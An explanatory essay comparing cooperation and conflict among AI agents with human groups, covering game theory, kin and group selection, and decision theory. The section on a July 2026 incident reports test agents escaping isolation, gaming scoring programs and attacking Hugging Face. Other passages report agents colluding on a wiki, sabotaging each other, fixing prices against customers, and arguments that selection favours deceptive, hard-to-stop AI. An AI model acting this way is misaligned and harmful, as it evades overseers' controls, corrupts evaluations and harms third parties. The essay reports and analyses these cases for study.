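# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents, compared with human groups

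## The games and the groups being compared

In biology and economics, cooperation means giving something up so that somebody else benefits. Defecting means keeping the gain without giving anything up. People cooperate with relatives, colleagues, trading partners and sometimes strangers they will never see again. This is hard to explain, because a person who accepted everyone's help and gave none back should do better than their neighbours. Researchers have found several explanations, including kinship, repeated dealings, reputation, punishment and contracts. Each works only under certain conditions, which human groups often meet but other groups may not.

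Groups of AI agents can face cooperation problems too, since companies and private users now run agents that share files, budgets and markets with other agents. It therefore matters whether what sustains cooperation among humans has any counterpart among agents. The companies and states that develop AI also have a cooperation problem over how fast to develop it, because each may gain by pressing ahead while the others hold back.

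### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) that has been given a goal and tools, and that acts over many steps with little supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and observes the result, which it uses to make the next plan. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense because it has no such loop. The model itself is not an agent either. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time, and each running instance has its own context, meaning the text it is currently processing.

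The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. An agent can also be a principal, as when one instance of Claude divides a job among several others and acts as their operator or user. Two instances of the same model can have different principals, and therefore different goals, as when each negotiates for a different person. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in such a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests.

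Agents can interact in several ways. A firm may run a team of them on one task. Different users' agents may draw on the same resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for the user, but it stops being so once everyone's assistant does it. Rival sellers may also each use an agent to set prices, and those agents then interact through the market without exchanging messages.

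Planned teams of agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding software, which starts worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents working for different employees might also encounter each other in a shared document or calendar. In June 2026, without anyone planning it, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass each other answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed the episode from the edit record. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards.

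### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory reduces such meetings to what each party can do and what each gets as a result. Its best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells who can each stay silent or betray the other. The payoffs used here come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is Player A's payoff.

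| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets one unit more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B. So two players who each try to get the most for themselves end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

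The same numbers describe an exchange of gifts. Each player starts with 1 unit and can keep it or give it to the other player, who values it at 2. If both keep their unit, each has 1. If both give, each has 2. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other player has 3. Cooperating means giving up *c* = 1, the cost, to provide the other player with a benefit *b* = 2. Each gift adds *b* − *c* = 1 to the total but leaves the giver 1 poorer than keeping the unit would have. The dilemma exists whenever *b* is larger than *c* and *c* is larger than zero. Later sections discuss what could make giving worthwhile anyway, which in most cases is that part of *b* returns to the giver.

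This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium (in full, Nash equilibrium), a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Checking each cell confirms this. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 1 by switching to defection. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

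An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Economists judge outcomes by a separate standard, Pareto optimality, which an outcome meets if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is the only cell in the table that fails this test. The cells where only one player defects pass it, since any change that helps the exploited player leaves the exploiter worse off. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak standard that does not measure fairness.

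### The stag hunt and the public goods game

Some groups fail to cooperate even though nobody is tempted to cheat. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets a payoff of 3. A hunter who chooses hare gets 2, whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
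| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. Both hunters do better in the first, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will hunt stag. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, then hunting stag is worth 3*p* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 2, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above two thirds. If A puts the probability at 60%, A does better hunting hare, despite thinking that B will probably hunt stag.

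Talking helps more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by persuading the other to hunt the stag, so an announcement of "stag" is believable. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is less believable because the player who makes it gains by breaking it.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a ten-player version of the stag hunt in which each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 10. Each player's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. If all ten choose 10, each earns 10. If one chooses 0 and the other nine choose 10, those nine each lose 10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, including 0.

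The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the payoffs work as if each player had 1 unit and could either keep it or put it in a common pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally among all three. Each unit contributed therefore returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one player keeps the unit and the others contribute, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1. The player who keeps the unit is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. If nobody contributes, each ends with 1.

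With *n* players and a pot that grows by a factor *r*, a contributor gets back *r*/*n* of each unit. Contributing benefits the group if *r* is above 1, but the contributor loses by it if *r* is below *n*. If *r* stays at 1.5 and the group grows from three players to ten, the contributor's return on each unit falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Shared fisheries and pastures pose the same problem in reverse, because people cooperate there by refraining from taking.

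### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite shared goals. Two self-driving cars that are both trying to let an ambulance through can still block it if one learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right. Hammond and colleagues count goals as shared only if the agents rank all outcomes identically, which excludes two people who want the same prize. Strictly, it also excludes the two hunters, since each would rather be the one holding the hare if the hunt fails, but their interests overlap so much that the stag hunt is still the natural model for this kind of failure.

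Conflict arises when parties with different goals end up in a costly struggle that leaves them worse off than necessary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines it broadly, as any outcome that is not Pareto optimal between parties whose interests partly overlap, so an overfished lake counts along with a lawsuit or a war. Oddly, this definition includes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma but excludes one-sided exploitation, which is Pareto optimal.

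Collusion is cooperation within a group that harms people outside it. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. Whether a group has failed can therefore depend on whose interests are considered. The agents on the wiki solved a hard coordination problem without help, but a tester who wanted to know what each agent could do on its own would call that collusion.

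Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

### How agents differ from people

None of these games specifies what the players are. Human players have one body, one past, and the knowledge that they will have to live with the consequences of their choices, but an AI agent may have none of these.

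Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs very little, and a developer can run one trained model millions of times. A population of agents may therefore consist largely of copies with the same character, and a single flaw can appear in all of them at once. Reid and colleagues point out that this does not happen in a workforce of independently minded employees. Copying also makes it unclear who the players are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. If they are one agent, there is no dilemma among them to solve. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) adds that an agent that splits into several continuations may have no single future self whose reputation is worth protecting.

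Designers and operators can choose how much an AI agent remembers, which partly determines whether it can hold a grudge or return a favour. An operator can end a run, wipe it and start again from the same point, or let several runs proceed in parallel with no knowledge of each other. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that many instances run briefly and work on one subtask without knowing what it is for. Designers can also give an agent a long record of its past dealings. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared how the same models cooperated with short and with long memories, an experiment that nobody could perform on a person. Records outside the agent can serve some of the same purposes as memory. The wiki's pages, for example, lasted days or weeks, long after the agents that wrote them had stopped running.

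Two footballers on the same team both want to win, but each may also want to be the one who scores. AI agents get their goals largely from their instructions, so a principal can give ten agents exactly the same objective. But agents also have tendencies that come from training. The models that Perrault and Wilder tested would give up some of their earnings to do one kind of task instead of another, although nobody had told them to prefer it.

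Finally, agents have read about human norms without living under them. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe Claude as having emerged mostly from human experience, though it is not human. A model has read many accounts of promises, gossip, shame and dismissal, but it has not lost a friend by breaking a promise. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent as they deter an employee, though they may still deter its principal. Training partly substitutes for these sanctions, since developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, but much of it happens before the agent meets the parties it will deal with.

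### From laboratory games to working groups

Most of the evidence comes from games like the ones above, and economists have long disputed how well such games predict people's behavior outside the laboratory. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) repeats the usual warning that small design details can change the result. Using these games to study language models raises additional problems.

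Experimenters pay human subjects so that their choices have real stakes. A model cannot collect the money, and Perrault and Wilder point out that it is unclear what a model would want instead. They used fictional credits, which work only to the extent that the model acts as if they have value. Models may also notice that they are in an experiment. In the basic version of Perrault and Wilder's study, 19% of GLM 5.3's responses mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation. The true rate of suspicion is probably higher, because even when the instructions announced an evaluation, only 46% of its responses mentioned one.

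Results also depend heavily on the model and the wording, so different experiments give different answers about whether AI cooperates more than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, against 37% for people. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in single-round games, while Claude Fable 5.1, in the differently worded setting of Perrault and Wilder, valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own. Several of the comparisons in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* are also weaker because the human figures come from earlier publications, not from people who played the same game under the same instructions.

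*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports on repeated prisoner's dilemmas in networks, with the same network structures and rules for models as for people. Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups, but individual agents did not behave like individual humans. When group averages match but individual behaviour differs, there is little reason to expect the match to hold under other conditions.

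Some evidence suggests that behaviour in the games predicts performance in practical work. Kumar and colleagues put 41 models through six games, then had the same models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in the ten-player effort game later produced more accurate reports, and behaviour in the games still predicted performance after the researchers controlled for general ability. However, the models were fairly small and the data were synthetic. Records of agents outside experiments, such as the wiki's, avoid the artificial setting but lack experimental control. De Marzo and colleagues could see what was on a page before an agent wrote there, but they had no log of what the agent had read.

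## Kinship and group competition in humans, copying and selection in AI agents

### Hamilton's rule

People make sacrifices for their children and siblings, and so do many animals. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours this. Relatives are more likely than other members of the population to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread even though each helper is worse off for helping.

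Suppose an inherited trait makes its carriers give the gift from the prisoner's dilemma, which costs the giver *c* = 1 and is worth *b* = 2 to the recipient. Everyone has one partner, and a share *p* of the population carries the trait. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely a carrier's partner is to carry the trait than a random member of the population is. A carrier's partner is also a carrier with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, which equals *p* at *r* = 0 and 1 at *r* = 1. The partner of someone without the trait is a carrier with probability (1 − *r*)*p*.

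Carriers pay *c* and receive *b* whenever the partner is also a carrier, so their average gain is *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c*. Non-carriers pay nothing and gain *b*(1 − *r*)*p*. The difference between the two is *rb* − *c*. Carriers do better, and so leave more offspring, when

*rb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule. For the gift, it becomes 2*r* > 1, so relatedness must exceed one half. The table shows the average payoffs when 10% of the population are givers, including the unit everyone starts with.

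| Partner | *r* | Givers' payoff | Keepers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| Unrelated person | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

A gift between full siblings exactly breaks even when the recipient gains twice what the giver loses. Between cousins, the recipient would have to gain more than eight times what the giver loses for the giving trait to spread. The trait spreads because carriers' gifts go to other carriers more often than chance would predict, whether or not anyone knows the rule.

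Kinship cannot explain cooperation among strangers. A stranger is no more likely than anyone else to carry the trait, so *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough for kin selection to favor helping. Yet *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* notes that humans cooperate extensively in large groups of unrelated people. In 2011, the anthropologist Kim Hill and colleagues examined 32 foraging societies and found that most people living in the same band were not close kin. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that human instincts evolved in small bands of relatives and now lead people in cities to help strangers.

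### Competition between groups

Groups of helpful people may beat groups of selfish ones. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces a version of this idea to Darwin. In its modern form, multilevel selection, selection between groups favours those with many givers, even though selection within each group favours people who keep their resources instead of giving.

Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, one with 90% givers and the other with 10%, and gifts go to random members of the giver's own group. Givers end up with 1.8 and keepers with 2.8 in the first group, compared with 0.2 and 1.2 in the second. Keepers do better in both groups, but the first group averages 1.9 per member and the second only 1.1. If people leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, givers fall from 90% to 85% of the first group and from 10% to 2% of the second. They still rise from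 50% to 55% of the whole population, because the first group grows so much more. If the groups start with 80% and 20% givers instead, the difference between them is too small to offset the decline within each group, and givers fall to 45% overall.

So groups have to differ a lot and stay different, but migration and intermarriage make them genetically more alike. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich therefore argue that the competition acted mainly on customs, a process they call cultural group selection. Newcomers adopt local customs, people copy the majority, and neighbours punish those who deviate, which keeps customs uniform within a group and distinct between groups. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that roughly 8% of cultural variation lies between neighbouring societies, against about 0.5% of genetic variation. That share serves as *r* in Hamilton's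 rule, so a custom of giving could spread if the benefit were about 13 times the cost, while a gene for giving would need a benefit 200 times the cost.

Successful customs spread when a group conquers or absorbs its neighbours, as *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* describes. They also spread when neighbours copy the customs or move into the group.

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a darker account in 2007. As *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* explains, each individual in their model is either altruistic or not and, independently, either parochial or tolerant. Altruists make sacrifices for their own group. Parochial individuals avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke fights with them. Neither altruism nor parochialism survives alone. Tolerant altruists lose out to free riders in their own group, while parochial people who aren't altruists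 give up the gains from trade and won't risk themselves in a war. Parochial altruists do fight, and groups with many of them tend to win and take over the losers' territory. In the simulations, the two traits evolved together because parochialism caused the wars in which altruism was an advantage.

Evidence from living people supports only part of this. The field experiments in *Cooperation and conflict* measured donations to schools and the return of lost letters among Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. People more exposed to the conflict helped the other side less but did not help their own side more. People who do cooperate in wartime may also be acting partly for themselves, since a defeat would hurt them too. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that the importance of outside conflict is still disputed, and that shared child-rearing and the need to find food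 together are rival explanations of human cooperation.

### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued about group selection since the 1960s. George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that individuals reproduce and die much faster than groups do, so free riders should take over a group long before a more cooperative group replaces it. Supporters largely accept this objection for animals, but reply that norms slow the takeover in human groups because free riders gain less when they are punished.

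Another objection is that group selection is only kin selection under a different name. In the example with 90% and 10% givers, a giver's partner is a giver 82% of the time and a keeper's partner is a giver 18% of the time. The difference, 0.64, is relatedness in Hamilton's sense, and 0.64 × 2 is more than 1. With 80% and 20% givers, the difference is 0.36, and 0.36 × 2 is less than 1. Both methods give the right answer. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued in 2007 that talk of group selection therefore adds confusion without adding predictions. Its supporters, including David Sloan Wilson, reply that two methods can give the same total while only one describes the cause. The people in the example have no family ties, and their relatedness comes entirely from how they are sorted into groups.

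In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow assumptions. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the rule. Much of the disagreement is about what *b* and *c* mean. If they are fixed properties of an act, the rule can fail, for instance when two gifts together are worth more than twice as much as one. If they are averages estimated from the whole population, the rule always holds, but it is less useful for prediction because the averages may change as the trait spreads.

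The debate about human culture is more about how cooperation arose historically. Steven Pinker argued against group selection in 2012, saying that groups do not copy themselves as genes do and that soldiers often fight because their rulers force or pay them to. Defenders of cultural group selection answer that customs need not copy themselves like genes as long as successful groups' customs spread. That seems right, but it does not settle how much human cooperation arose this way. Punishment and reputation can make cooperation benefit the individual, and a custom that benefits the individual can spread without competition between groups.

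### Copies with different instructions

Hamilton's mechanism gives no grounds for setting *r* = 1 and expecting two instances of one model to cooperate, even though they are more alike than identical twins. An instance that earns credits in a game does not thereby increase the number of copies of its weights. Relatedness is also measured relative to the rest of the population, so if every agent in a market is a copy of the same model, no recipient is a closer relative than any other.

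Instances with the same weights can still have different goals, because they can be given different instructions. When Anthropic told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, the instances sabotaged each other's work.

Some models treat their own kind better when nobody has set them against each other. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven settings to measure how much each seemed to consider other models' welfare, for example by supporting a subagent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for their own model family than for others. The result gives no evidence that kin selection caused this resemblance to nepotism, and the researchers stress that they could measure only apparent regard.

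### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Copies may have a different reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent knows that its partner is a copy that reasons exactly as it does. If the agent decides to cooperate, the copy presumably will too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a game between an agent and its perfect psychological twin, in which each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Defecting would gain either player an extra $1,000 if the other's choice stayed the same, but that choice may change too.

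The match need not be perfect. Let *ρ* be the probability that the twin gives if the agent gives, minus the probability that the twin gives if the agent keeps. An agent that gives pays *c* and expects *b* times the first probability. An agent that keeps pays nothing and expects *b* times the second. Giving has the higher expected payoff when

*ρb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with correlation in place of relatedness. For the gift costing 1 and worth 2, *ρ* must exceed one half. If the twin matches the agent's choice with probability *m*, whichever choice the agent makes, then *ρ* = 2*m* − 1, so the two must match more than 75% of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends cooperating with an opponent that matches 90% of the time, which gives *ρ* = 0.8. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers twins that match 80% of the time, which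 gives *ρ* = 0.6, also above one half. In the million-dollar game, where the gift is worth a thousand times its cost, almost any positive correlation is enough.

Causal decision theorists reject the inference. They hold that an agent should choose by what its action would cause, and the agent's action does not cause the twin's. With the twin's choice held fixed, keeping the gift is better by 1, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They agree that an agent's giving is evidence that its twin gives too, but they don't count the twin's giving as an effect of the agent's choice. Similarly, if a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, stopping smoking would suggest that a person lacked the gene but wouldn't change whether they had it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce as defenders of defecting even against a perfect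 copy.

Two such agents leave with $1,000 each when each could have had $1 million. Their critics consider this a decisive objection. The causal theorist answers that, given what the twin did, each player would have been $1,000 poorer by cooperating. On this view, the game rewards people for being irrational.

Evidential decision theory, by contrast, recommends giving whenever the correlation is strong enough, whatever its source. Functional decision theory also recommends giving to an exact copy, but on the grounds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that behave alike without sharing a decision procedure, and in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the functional decision theory agent stops cooperating when it faces a causal decision theorist.

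For AI, much of this disagreement disappears when we consider the developer's choice. A developer who trains a model that will run as thousands of copies causes all of them to behave as they do, so even a causal decision theorist can advise the developer to train the model to cooperate with its copies. The disagreement remains only for a copy that is already running and must decide whether to cooperate.

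### Sameness without cooperation

Copies do behave alike, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) documents. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate working version of the code, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

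This sameness did not make the agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. The twin argument works only if the partner's choice changes when the agent's choice does and the agent takes this into account, so two agents that always defect gain nothing from matching perfectly.

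Cooperation between copies is just as hard to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a six-player game in which the players must jointly contribute enough to avert the risk of a shared loss. Most models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk, even zero. Several of them could identify the better choice and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. A group of copies that contribute the same amount regardless of risk can therefore appear to be responding sensibly to a threat.

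Similar agents are at a clear disadvantage when they need to do different things. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000. People in a crowded queue also get in one another's way, but some give up, come back later or don't think of automating their requests. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and often different underlying models, but still less than humans in the same situation. The comparison with humans is a prediction, since no people took part in these experiments.

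### Agents that gave up their own task

The most striking cases of apparent altruism among agents come from a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

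Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, and looked for ways to trick the scoring program into passing them anyway. Some of the necessary experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. In one, an agent would set a tripwire to report on the scoring program after the agent had submitted its answer. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it could learn nothing from the report, and a fault in the tripwire might make it fail. Several agents set one up anyway. Another experiment required an agent to crash its own target program, with no way to restore it.

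METR describes an agent called EARLY[big] that had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for such a test. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, 53927, announced a risky experiment after being encouraged to volunteer by a fellow agent. It never reported back, and its record ends shortly afterwards.

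How much these agents gave up is less clear. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own chances, because they had seen the answer to their exercise illegitimately and expected the scoring program to disqualify them. In terms of Hamilton's rule, they thought *c* was close to zero and *b* was large, since the result might help hundreds of others, so even weak concern for those others would be enough to make volunteering worthwhile. The agent that had invented the tripwire weighed the same trade-off when it still had something to lose, and removed its own device minutes before submitting. METR could not find out how EARLY[big]'s experiment ended, or confirm that another reluctant volunteer went through with its test.

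Even so, the agents shared discoveries freely, and METR noticed no free-riding. In a human group of this size, some members would probably take the answers and contribute nothing. Self-interest partly explains the sharing, since a general trick for fooling the scorer would have helped nearly every agent. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and a wish to help peers or return favours in 21, but METR did not check these classifications closely.

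Being copies doesn't obviously explain this behavior either. At least two different models took part, and in the reasoning METR quotes, the volunteers refer to "peers", the "team" and the "collective" but don't argue that an identical agent would make the same choice. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three other hypotheses. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may give in to pressure. Models have also absorbed many human stories of solidarity and sacrifice, and some may have had training that rewarded a group's result. The first hypothesis fits several of the cases well. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But pressure doesn't explain why some agents set tripwires after only reading about the idea.

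### Rivalry between groups of agents

If competition between groups helped make humans cooperative, it might do the same for agents. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this with repeated prisoner's dilemmas among six agents running on the same small model. In one condition, every agent played every other and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only against the other team. A third condition combined the two, so agents played both teammates and rivals. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

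| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the models cooperated most when both conditions applied, as a 2024 theory by Charles Efferson and colleagues predicts for humans. Cogito did not, and it also understood the game least well.

The increase in cooperation may have a simpler explanation, because the instructions changed along with the structure. Agents were told to maximise the group's score, or both scores, instead of only their own. Against a teammate, mutual cooperation gives the group 6 points, one-sided defection gives it 5 and mutual defection gives it 2. An agent maximising the group's score therefore faces no dilemma against a teammate and should always cooperate. Only the combined condition included matches between teammates, and Tonini and Galke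 attribute most of the increase to them. Cooperation also rose in first rounds, when agents couldn't identify their opponents, but two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates. The experiment shows that agents respond to being put in teams, but it involved no selection, since the models stayed the same throughout.

The other half of Choi and Bowles's account is hostility to outsiders. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 18 models in small societies, typically of eight agents, divided into two groups with meaningless names. Earlier studies had found that a group label alone makes models favour their own group. Chen found the same when agents lost nothing by giving, but when they could keep the points for themselves, the label's typical effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

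The behaviour the agents had seen mattered more. After ten rounds of watching members favour their own group, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave their own side about 3.5 to 8 points more than the label alone would explain, and they extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label. When Chen wrote the history so that both groups shared equally, the favouritism almost vanished. When the agent's own group appeared to favour the other side, the bias reversed in all 15 models. So the agents mostly copied the behaviour they saw. In the Choi and Bowles model, parochialism is inherited and takes generations to change, whereas some of these agents acquired the bias within two rounds.

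Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after live play. But Astra favoured one side when Chen gave it an invented history of polarised groups, so its even-handedness depended on a history with little favouritism.

### What selects AI behaviour

Evolution needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well those traits spread. AI has all of these, though people do much of the selecting. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the team's total, an agent raises it by giving up 1 unit to provide others with 2, so training strengthens the habit of giving. If each agent is scored only on what it gets for itself, giving lowers its score. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed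 that simple learners scored only on their own gains end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed, much as a causal decision theorist would.

After training, developers choose which models to release, and customers choose which to use. These choices can favour different traits for different tasks. Someone who wants help with a letter may prefer a considerate model, but someone who wants an agent to haggle over a car will prefer the one that gets the lowest price, and has little reason to value its kindness to the seller.

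Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that such pressures will produce selfish AI. He calls a system selfish if it promotes its own spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Because companies and armed forces compete, he expects them to hand more decisions to the most effective AI agents. Agents that deceive, gain influence and ignore moral limits will often be more effective, and those that are hard to switch off will last longer. Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind human altruism will protect people, because humans are not an AI system's kin and a much more capable system might gain little from trading favours with them.

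Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this resembles dog breeding more than life in the wild, where wolves had to look after themselves. Breeders chose dogs for obedience. If people decide which AI systems to copy, and they prefer docile ones, competition could make AI more docile. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be serious if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

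The breeding analogy works only for traits that the breeder can see. A developer who rewards honest-looking answers also rewards skilful deception, and a buyer under pressure from rivals may knowingly accept a ruthless agent because it wins. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where results are easy to measure but conduct is not, and weaker where customers directly experience how an agent treats them.

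Selection can also act on whole teams of agents. A firm that buys a model for a team of fifty agents chooses fifty copies at once, so a model whose copies obstruct one another is likely to lose customers. This is close to the most favourable case for group selection, with large differences between groups and hardly any within them. But it favours cooperation only within the team, and only as far as the buyer benefits. In one of Anthropic's market experiments, competing sellers' agents matched one another's prices to the penny without exchanging a message. This cooperation came at the customers' expense, and the sellers would have had no reason to replace the agents.

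## Repeated dealings between the same partners

Two people who are neither related nor on the same side still have a reason to cooperate if they will meet again. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping a non-relative who is likely to return the help later, as long as helpers stop helping those who don't return it. One of his examples was the cleaner fish, which eats parasites from inside a larger fish's mouth. The larger fish could swallow the cleaner, but it would soon need another one. Biologists use the term "direct reciprocity" for cooperation that lasts because the same partners meet again.

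### The value of another round

Suppose A and B play the standard prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and after every round there is a probability *δ* that they will play another. B cooperates until A defects once and then defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. The game lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average. If A cooperates throughout, A gets 2 in every round and expects a total of 2/(1 − *δ*). If A defects now, A gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

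2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so

*δ* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is what A gains in the current round by defecting, and the denominator is the difference between A's payoff from exploiting a partner and its payoff from mutual defection. If a gift lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, the condition becomes *δb* ≥ *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

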